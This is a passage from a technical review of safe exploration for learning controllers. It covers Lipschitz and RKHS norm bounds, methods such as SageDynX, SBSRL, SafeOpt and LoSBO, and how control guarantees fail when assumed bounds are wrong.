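The lower bound comes from a simple machine whose next state depends only on the action and whose reward equals the next state. Learning to control it means finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy readings, and Jonathan Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 a lower bound on how many readings that takes. Their result doesn't assume any safety limits, so it also applies to a learner that ignores them. For this kernel, the number of tests a safe learner needs therefore grows almost as slowly with the required accuracy as any learner's could. The constants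 can still be enormous, as the effect of the plan's length shows.

Smoother dynamics need fewer tests. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider machines with random disturbances and controllers with m adjustable parameters. They describe smoothness by a number ν, which roughly counts how many derivatives the system's behaviour has. The number of iterations needed to bring the uncertainty below η grows slightly faster than

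(1/η)^(2/(1 − α)), with α = (m + 1)/(m + 1 + 2ν).

For two parameters, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 1,000 times as many iterations when ν = 3 and about 180 times as many when ν = 12. Each iteration also repeats the same control many times to estimate how the disturbances spread the outcomes. With N iterations and four state variables, the number of repeats the theorem requires grows as N⁵ for ν = 3 and as N^1.4 for ν = 12, so the total number of runs rises much faster than the number of iterations.

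### Exploring only what the task requires

A learner rarely needs to explore its whole safe zone. If the engineer with the dial only wants a response of 1, three tests are enough with L = 2, while covering most of the safe range takes 11.

SageDynX decides when it has learned enough by comparing two rewards. The optimistic reward is the best that any model in the model set would permit, and the pessimistic reward is the best that the learner can guarantee under all of those models. The best achievable reward lies between the two, apart from small tolerances, so further exploration can improve the reward only slightly once they are close. Until then, the learner looks for informative measurements that also bring it closer to the optimistic plan. As soon as it has such a measurement, it updates its model and makes a new plan without first returning to the safe set. It always has a safe way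 back to that set, which it rarely has to use.

Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with a two-stage learner that explores first and pursues the reward afterwards. A simulated drone had to fly a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and a simulated car had to follow a race track. The two-stage learner explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. Over ten random seeds for each task, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as the two-stage learner, with error measured relative to a controller that knew the exact dynamics. SageDynX also did far better than a controller that never updated its model.

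The comparison somewhat favours SageDynX, because the two-stage learner doesn't try to follow the path while it explores, and the experimenters fixed how long that phase lasted. But the fixed exploration time is also a weakness of the two-stage learner, since nobody knows in advance how much exploration a task needs. For the car, SageDynX computed a sequence of actions in about 32 milliseconds, using a finite number of sampled models to approximate the full model set.

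Prajapat and colleagues ran a simulated unicycle with known dynamics and unknown obstacles 40 times in ten environments. Replanning after each measurement was faster than returning to the start, and knowing a Lipschitz constant for the safety function made exploration faster still. With the constant, the robot can certify a larger region as safe and needs to measure only near that region's edge. When the robot only had to reach a goal, limiting measurements to the edge helped little because it was already measuring near there.

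How much exploration the learner can skip depends on the layout. In one test, a simulated car had to get around a large obstacle and explored almost the whole area, taking 146 measurements. In another, the goal was unsafe, and the car settled at the best position it could safely reach, without exploring the whole area. No run broke a safety limit. However, the error band was only about 1.7 standard deviations wide on each side instead of the theoretical value, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these runs.

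### Exploration as a constraint

Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), which Vignola and colleagues published in May 2026, works in episodes, with the machine returning to a starting state after a fixed number of steps. It also uses a weaker definition of safety. Each step has a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a limit d. A single episode may exceed d if others stay far enough below it.

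The computer first draws enough functions from a Gaussian process that one of them probably lies within ζ of the true dynamics, as in the sample-count theorem described earlier. Whenever new data narrow the error band, it clips each function to the band by moving any value outside to the nearest edge. If the true dynamics lie inside the band, clipping can't move a function further from them. The expected cost of a policy must then stay below d under every sampled function, with a margin of

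ζ · √n · T² · c_max / λ

for n state variables, T steps, a largest cost per step of c_max and Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ.

This margin grows with the square of the episode's length rather than exponentially, because when two models predict next states that differ by much less than the noise, their possible outcomes overlap almost completely and the models rarely lead to different results. This advantage disappears when there is very little noise, since the noise level λ is in the denominator.

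The margin can require extreme precision. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the machine has two state variables, the noise is 0.1, the largest cost per step is 1, and the initial policy stays 1 below the limit. Then ζ must be less than 0.000007, and the theorem would require a vast number of samples, whereas Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes.

Many learners encourage exploration by adding a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, which engineers have to tune. SBSRL instead chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among the safe policies that encounter at least a set total amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this minimum, the requirement doesn't affect the choice. If no safe policy can meet it, exploration ends. Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration ends after finitely many episodes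 and that the final policy is close to the best one that can be reached safely.

SBSRL met the safety limit in every episode on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart, with five random seeds each. A version that checked only the central estimate broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that ignored the reward for the first three or five episodes. If the exploration threshold is too high, no safe policy can meet it and exploration ends early, but a very low threshold can slow learning.

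The main simulations drew the dynamics afresh at every step, a shortcut that the theory doesn't cover. This can understate uncertainty, as the section on probabilistic models explained. In a separate comparison, functions that stayed fixed throughout learning gave similar results, with no violations. The final reward was −190 instead of −185 for the pendulum and −275 both ways for the cart. Drawing new functions after each episode led to slight violations with the cart.

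### What neural networks give up

Gaussian processes are too slow for machines with many inputs, so Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks to control a small remote-controlled race car. The car receives 60 commands per second. Because its motors and sensors have delays, the controller also needs recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. Before learning online, the networks trained on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy. The car then had 75 episodes of driving around a stack of tyres to a goal, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

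SBSRL improved on the original policy and kept the cost, which was the energy the car lost in collisions, below the limit throughout. The limit allowed light contact with the tyres, so the car did not avoid collisions entirely. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

With neural networks, SBSRL can no longer prove that its policies are safe or that it has explored enough, because the sample-count theorem doesn't cover networks and their disagreement is only a rough indicator of the error. In simulation, five networks were enough to keep the cart and pole safe. Adding more increased the distance from the limit but slightly reduced performance.

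*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) also uses disagreement between networks. It trains a safety filter entirely in simulations with the learned model, where the filter has to avoid both failures and states in which the networks disagree. For a single action between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number. The sign gives the safe direction, and the size determines how many actions are forbidden. An output of 0.75 permits only actions of at least 0.5, while 0.25 permits any action of at least −0.5. Training rewards the filter for keeping the simulated machine safe and penalises large outputs, so the filter intervenes no more than it has to.

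As the model improves, the filter permits more actions. On a cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, Eisele and colleagues report about a hundredth as many failures during training as earlier methods had. The remaining failures would still matter on expensive hardware.

### Regions that no safe learner can reach

Exploration usually stays in the part of the safe zone where it began. If the machine's response rises above 1.8 at dial setting 4 and falls back below it at setting 5, the engineer cannot safely find out that the settings beyond 5 are safe. Prajapat and colleagues therefore compare SageDynX only with policies connected to those already known to be safe by a continuous chain of safe policies. Vignola and colleagues use a similar restriction.

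Whether the engineer can cross from one safe region to another can depend on the safety margin. Suppose the response stays at 1.77 from setting 4 to setting 5 and drops afterwards. All these settings are safe because the limit is 1.8, but if readings can be off by 0.05, the response could be 1.82, so the engineer can't enter the stretch. If a better sensor reduces the error to 0.02, the response is at most 1.79, which is 0.01 below the limit. With L = 2, the engineer can then advance by 0.005 per test and needs 200 tests to get across. With a perfect sensor, 67 tests would be enough.

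Brogat-Motte and colleagues describe the same effect in their simulations. Regions where the probability of staying safe is close to the required minimum form bottlenecks, which slow exploration and can stop it.

Some machines can't explore up to the edge of their region. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only turn counterclockwise. To find exactly where an obstacle begins, the pendulum would have to move towards it, and by the time it detected the danger it could no longer turn back. The researchers' proof of complete exploration therefore covers only machines that can make small corrections in every direction around their path, which include most cars, wheeled robots and drones.

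### When safety costs little

Strict safety requirements usually limit what a learner can discover. Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a square with a turbulent patch. The learner chose two directions of travel for each trip. The vehicle had to stay in the square and return to a small central disk, each with a required probability. After 1,000 iterations, the researchers tested how well the learned model predicted the probability of staying safe on randomly chosen trips.

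| Required probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No requirement | 0.002 |

These are very large errors for a quantity between 0 and 1. They include errors on trips far from any the learner had tried, where the model's predictions fall towards zero for lack of data. The accuracy guarantee covers only trips the learner has certified as safe, so the table mainly shows how much of the space stayed unexplored.

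In some problems, however, safety limits help the learner. Benjamin Schiffer and Lucas Janson (2024), in *Stronger Regret Bounds for Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, consider a system of the form

next state = a · state + b · action + noise,

where a and b are unknown and the state must stay within an interval. They measure the learner's regret, which is its total extra cost compared with a safe controller that knows a and b. After T steps the regret is at most proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as without safety limits.

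Without limits on the state, the ideal controller always applies an action proportional to the state, −K · state. As the section on measurements showed, the learner can't separate a from b with such data unless it adds random perturbations, which make its control worse. With limits, the controller must act differently whenever noise drives the state close to the edge of the interval. These corrections break the fixed proportion between state and action, so the learner can separate a from b without deliberate perturbations.

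The learner gets this information only if the noise is large enough to push the state to the edge regularly. For less favourable noise, Schiffer and Janson prove a regret of about T^(2/3). Over 10,000 steps, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. Their proofs cover only linear systems with one state variable and one action, although they expect the main idea to carry over to larger systems.

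## When an assumed bound is wrong

Every guarantee described so far depends on an assumed bound, such as a Lipschitz constant, a noise bound or an RKHS norm bound. A bound that is too large slows or stops exploration, as the previous section showed. If the bound is too small, the model set may exclude the true dynamics, and a plan that works under every model in the set can then fail on the real machine.

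In the dial example, the true response is half the setting, the limit is 1.8 and readings can be off by up to 0.05. After a reading of 0 at setting 0, the engineer may go up to setting 1.75/L.

| Assumed L | First permitted setting | True response there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.45 | 3.89 | 1.94 |
| 0.4 | 4.375 | 2.19 |

If L is ten times too high, the engineer has to run many extra tests, but an L only 20 percent too low leads to a violation on the first test. An L of 0.49 would also be too low but would do no harm here, because the reading at setting 0 was exact and the allowance for reading errors is enough to cover the mistake in L.

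### Estimating L from data

Engineers who have no physical argument for L often estimate it from measurements. The slope between two exact measurements can never exceed the true L, so the largest observed slope is either equal to L or too low. Noise can make the estimate too high. If two settings are 0.01 apart and each reading is off by 0.05, the errors alone can produce a slope of 10.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that without measurements at every input, nobody can estimate an upper bound on L, only a lower one. Rounding up helps to some extent. Suppose the engineer rounds the largest observed slope up to the next of the values 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. If the true L is 0.9, the estimate becomes valid once the data contain a slope above 0.5. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves that such estimates become valid after finitely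 many random measurements. But the measurements must cover the whole range of inputs, and the engineer can't tell when the estimate has become valid.

In 1996, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang proposed a way to extrapolate beyond the largest observed slope. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, built a robot planner on it. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of inputs and record the largest slope in the batch.
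2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded slopes. This distribution has a highest possible value, and that value is the estimate of L.
4. Check the fit with a statistical test, then add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit.

Knuth and colleagues applied the method to the difference between a simulated robot's true dynamics and a neural network's predictions. If this difference has a Lipschitz constant L, the network's error anywhere in a trusted region is at most L times the largest distance from a point in the region to its nearest training point, plus the largest training error. The planner keeps the path inside the trusted region and uses feedback to keep the robot within that error of the path.

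| | Quadrotor | Seven-joint arm |
|---|---|---|
| Samples used to estimate L | 1,000,000 | 1,696 |
| Estimate from the fit | 0.205 | 0.156 |
| Added margin | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Limit on distance from the planned path | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| Largest distance observed | about 0.01 | 0.107 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 in 500 plans | 0 in 20 plans |

The arm used almost all of its allowance, so there was little room for an underestimate. The planner needs three estimates, each with a confidence level of 97.5 percent, so the confidence level for the whole guarantee is about 93 percent. That figure is exact only for infinitely large batches. The method also requires a machine without noise, because two different results from the same input would give an infinite slope.

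Random samples can easily miss a small steep region. Suppose the function is steep only in a region that covers a tenth of the range of each input. With one input, a random pair has a 1 percent chance of lying entirely in that region. With three inputs, the chance is one in a million. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that n random samples give a poor estimate by

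3 · exp(−n · κ · δ^(2d − 1)),

where d is the number of inputs, δ is the tolerated error and κ is a constant that depends on d. By this bound, halving the tolerated error takes twice as many samples with one input, 32 times as many with three and about 524,000 times as many with ten. Huang, Roberts and Calliess published further results on the number of samples in 2023.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that every measurement used to estimate L must be safe, but the learner needs L to know which measurements are safe. The learner can sample at random inside its initial safe zone, but it needs a value of L that also holds outside.

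### Lowering L until exploration succeeds

Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate of L and gradually lowering it until a reasonable solution appears. They add that L must never fall below its true value, but their procedure doesn't detect when it does. Lowering L always removes candidate models, so the safe zone grows or stays the same whether or not those candidates were wrong.

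Suppose the response rises by 0.5 per unit up to setting 2.5 and by 1.5 per unit after that, and the dial moves in steps of 0.5. With L = 2, which is a valid bound, the engineer has to stop at setting 2. Lowering L to 1.2 permits setting 2.5. The test there goes well, and all the readings still lie on a line with a slope of 0.5, but 1.2 is below the true value of 1.5. If the engineer is encouraged by this result and lowers L to 1, the rule permits setting 3, where the response is 2.0.

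In the double-integrator test of safe equilibrium exploration, the learner found 1 percent of the safe zone with L = 2.00 and all of it with L = 1.90. An engineer who followed the advice would have stopped at 1.90. That value was valid because it exceeded the true constant, 1.73, but the sudden success did not prove this. Yang and colleagues tested no value below 1.73 on this system, so their results don't show what happens when L is set too low. Exploration can show that a smaller L would be useful, but the reason to believe it is valid has to come from elsewhere, such as a limit on a motor's torque.

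### The criticism of norm bounds

Fiedler and colleagues argue that the RKHS norm bound B is harder to justify than a Lipschitz constant. Engineers can often say how fast a quantity can change, but not how large the norm can be. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, for example as an energy that penalises rapid oscillations, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that none of these descriptions lets engineers derive an upper bound from what they can realistically know. Measurements don't give an upper bound either, because the simplest function through the data has a norm no larger than that of the true function.

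*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure in practice that methods like SafeOpt are safe while their safety depends on a norm bound. New methods, including the sampling-based learner of Vignola and colleagues, still assume such a bound.

Fiedler and colleagues also tested error bands of two standard deviations, like those Berkenkamp and colleagues used. They generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each function. On average, 27 percent of the bands did not contain the whole function.

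They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run. The last column of the table shows how far the best setting got from the safety threshold to the function's maximum, as a fraction of that distance.

| Method | Runs that never began to explore | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
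| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (the true norm) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

SafeOpt's accepted risk was 1 percent. With an assumed norm bound of B = 2.5, the average risk across functions stayed below that, but the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the risk was 13 times the accepted level. Setting B to twice the true norm kept every run safe but prevented most of them from exploring at all.

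The length scale matters too. In another test, SafeOpt had the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, which implies a much smoother function. On the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs broke the limit.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, in the last row of the table, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It treats a setting as safe only if an earlier reading y, taken at distance d, satisfies

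y − E − L · d ≥ h,

where E is the noise bound and h is the lowest safe value. This is the lower side of the Lipschitz envelope. The Gaussian process only chooses which of the safe settings to test next, so a poor statistical model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty.

In the experiments, L was correct because Fiedler and colleagues computed it from the true function, which no real learner has. They took the largest slope on a fine grid and added 10 percent. LoSBO also lacks a proof that it explores everything it safely could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes doesn't.

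*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, notes that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial either. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also assumes that L is known, and argues that L can be easier to estimate from data than a norm. LoSBO still needs a bound on L that measurements can't confirm, but an engineer can discuss that bound in physical terms.

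### Estimating the norm

*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable norm bound that isn't overly cautious as an open problem. One workaround it mentions is to multiply the norm of the simplest function through the data by a safety factor. For the first two dial readings and a length scale of 1, that norm is 0.63. The bound used earlier, B = 2, corresponds to a factor of about 3, but the readings provide no basis for choosing 3 over 2 or 10.

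Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the fixed factor with simulation. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings, ranks them by norm, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. In 200 tests with known norms, the estimate was too low twice. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt broke the safety limit when it assumed a norm of 1 and missed the best setting when it assumed 25. The new method found the best setting without breaking the limit. It also tuned the controller of a real inverted pendulum in 30 tests without a violation.

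The guarantee requires the true function's norm to behave like another draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption about which functions are likely. If the real machine's function is rougher than the random ones, the estimate can be too low.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* extrapolates instead. As measurements become denser, the norm of the simplest function through them rises towards the true norm, and for some common kernels theory predicts the form of this rise. The method fits a curve to the rise and uses the curve's end point as its estimate. For one sine function, the estimated upper bound was 4.49873 and the true norm was 4.49880, so the estimate was very accurate but slightly too low. The method needs exact measurements on a dense grid, with up to 6,561 points for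 two inputs, and every point must be safe to measure. This suits an engineer who wants to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation and can query the original freely, but a learner still exploring an unknown machine doesn't have such data.

A third approach does not use the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) draws random functions that fit the data and uses the highest and lowest values among them as the error band. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions for a band that holds with 90 percent probability. A newer theory, which counts how many of the functions touch the edge of the band, required only 674 for the final band. Here too, the guarantee depends on how well the random functions represent the real one.

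### Noticing a wrong bound

Data can expose a wrong bound by leaving the model set empty. In the dial example with L = 0.4, the reading of 2.19 at setting 4.375 empties the set because it requires a slope of at least 0.48, even if both readings have the largest possible error, but by then the response has already broken the limit. If the engineer had never moved the dial by more than 1 at a time, the reading of 1.0 at setting 2 would have required a slope of at least 0.45 and revealed the mistake in time. Short steps are therefore a useful precaution even when the assumed L permits long ones.

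An empty set could mean that L is too small, the noise exceeded its bound, or the machine changed. Until the engineer finds out which, the learner should stop exploring and hand over to a more cautious controller.

Fisac and colleagues' drone compares the disturbances it measures in flight with those its model predicts. If they no longer agree, even without a complete contradiction, the controller lowers the confidence assigned to the model and shrinks the region in which the learning policy may act, so the safety controller takes over earlier. This fallback works only if the drone still has enough room to recover and the safety controller can handle the actual disturbance.

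Another precaution is to start with several models, as in a learner that Nathan Fulton and André Platzer described in 2019. Each model comes with a formal proof of which actions are safe under it. The learner takes only actions that are safe under all the models that still fit its observations. A car might begin with models for dry, wet and icy roads and drive as if on ice until its measurements rule ice out. If the road is covered in oil and no model describes that, the proofs don't apply.

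A wrong model set doesn't always lead to an accident. Yang and colleagues note that the learner stays safe if, for every state and action, the set contains a next state at least as dangerous as the true one. If a test gives a response of 1.2 and the model set predicts 1.3 to 1.7, the set is wrong but overestimates the danger. Nobody can check this condition in advance because it depends on the true dynamics, which are unknown.

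### Tolerating a few outliers

A single faulty sensor reading can also empty the model set or, worse, remove the true model and leave others. In the earlier example with one unknown parameter *a*, the three measurements allowed 0.8 to 1.0, 0.8 to 0.9 and −0.1 to 1.9. If a fourth, faulty measurement allowed only 1.2 to 1.4, no value of *a* would fit all four.

The learner can instead keep every value that conflicts with at most one measurement. That leaves 0.8 to 0.9, so the faulty reading does no harm. However, the rule leaves a larger model set when nothing is wrong. With only the first three measurements, it keeps 0.8 to 1.0, twice as wide as the range those measurements jointly justify.

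The engineer also has to choose how many outliers to allow. If two readings are faulty and the rule allows only one, it may still exclude the true value. And if the fourth reading was correct because the machine had just changed, the rule discards the first evidence of that change.

### Regions without data

A bound can be wrong in regions the learner hasn't measured, even if no measurement contradicts it. Suppose the response of the dial machine rises by 0.5 per unit up to setting 3 and by 2 per unit beyond it. Every reading up to setting 3 is consistent with L = 0.5. From the reading of 1.5 at setting 3, the learner then infers that the response at setting 3.5 is at most 1.75 and allows that setting, but the actual response there is 2.5. More readings below setting 3 would not have prevented this error.

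This case is realistic because machines often behave differently near their limits, as a drone does close to the floor. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example from controller tuning. If each state is *a* times the previous one, then after 100,000 steps the state has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value for *a* = 0.9999 and grown about 22,000-fold for *a* = 1.0001. The outcome changes most sharply at the boundary between stable and unstable behaviour, and a safe learner has data only from the stable side.

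To keep this steep boundary from inflating the estimate elsewhere, Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small regions around each tested setting. This speeds up exploration, but each local estimate relies on the same assumption about the random functions as the global one.

### Impacts and contact

Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a ball falls at 3 metres per second and keeps 80 percent of its speed when it bounces. If it hits the floor just before the end of a time step, it ends the step moving upwards at 2.4 metres per second. If it starts a hundredth of a millimetre higher, it may still be falling at 3. The final velocities differ by 5.4 metres per second, and dividing by the difference in height gives a slope of 540,000 per second. Each halving of the height difference doubles the slope, as long as only the lower start leads to a bounce, so every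 finite L excludes the true dynamics.

Real surfaces give way a little, so the Lipschitz constant is finite but often too large to be useful. Suppose a 1-kilogram robot foot is on ground with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. In a time step of one millisecond, each extra millimetre of depth changes the foot's next speed by about 0.1 metres per second, a slope of 100. While the foot is in the air, its height has no effect on its next speed, but if a single L of 100 covers both situations, a measurement taken one centimetre away still leaves that speed uncertain by 1 metre per second in either direction.

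An engineer who knows what causes the jump can use one model for flight and another for contact, each with its own moderate L. Near the floor, the transition set must include the outcomes of both models. If the engineer knows the floor's height to within a centimetre, only steps that end within that centimetre have two possible outcomes, and a pessimistic planner has to be safe for both. The approach fails if the robot meets an unexpected obstacle.

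The 2026 method of Tokmak and colleagues can include jumps in its random functions. They tested this with step functions, and the band contained the true function after one reading and after fifteen. The true function had one input and came from the same family as the random ones, and the test did not involve the dynamics of a machine with contacts. A jump much larger than any in the random functions could still fall outside the band.

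### Machines that change over time

A system's dynamics can change as batteries run down, tyres wear and loads shift. Most of the methods in the preceding sections assume that the dynamics stay the same, so an old measurement counts as much as a new one. Safe equilibrium exploration, for example, measures each state-action pair only once.

Suppose wear slowly raises the slope of the dial machine's response from 0.5 to 0.6. At setting 1, the response rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Reading errors of 0.05 each could explain that difference, so the model set doesn't become empty. At setting 3.5, which the engineer had certified as safe, the response rises from 1.75 to 2.1.

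The learner can allow for such changes if it knows how fast they can happen. If the response at any fixed setting changes by at most ρ per day, a reading y that is k days old gives the upper limit

y + w̄ + L · distance + ρ · k.

Time becomes one more input with its own Lipschitz constant, ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a reading of 1.5 at setting 3 shows that the setting will stay safe for 25 days. The response could reach 1.81 on the 26th day, so the engineer must retest the setting or move to a lower one before then. The safe zone, which only grew in the earlier sections, now shrinks wherever the learner stops measuring.

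A learner with a parameter set can make the same allowance by widening the set before each new measurement. If *a* lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and can change by 0.01 per step, it may lie anywhere from 0.79 to 0.91 at the next step. Deleting measurements after a fixed time is simpler, but it is safe only if the machine hardly changes during that time.

Like L, the drift bound ρ can be too small, and no drift bound covers a sudden fault such as a broken propeller. After such a fault, old measurements may be worse than none, because they rule out the machine's new behaviour. The learner must then detect the fault quickly and have a fallback controller that still works.
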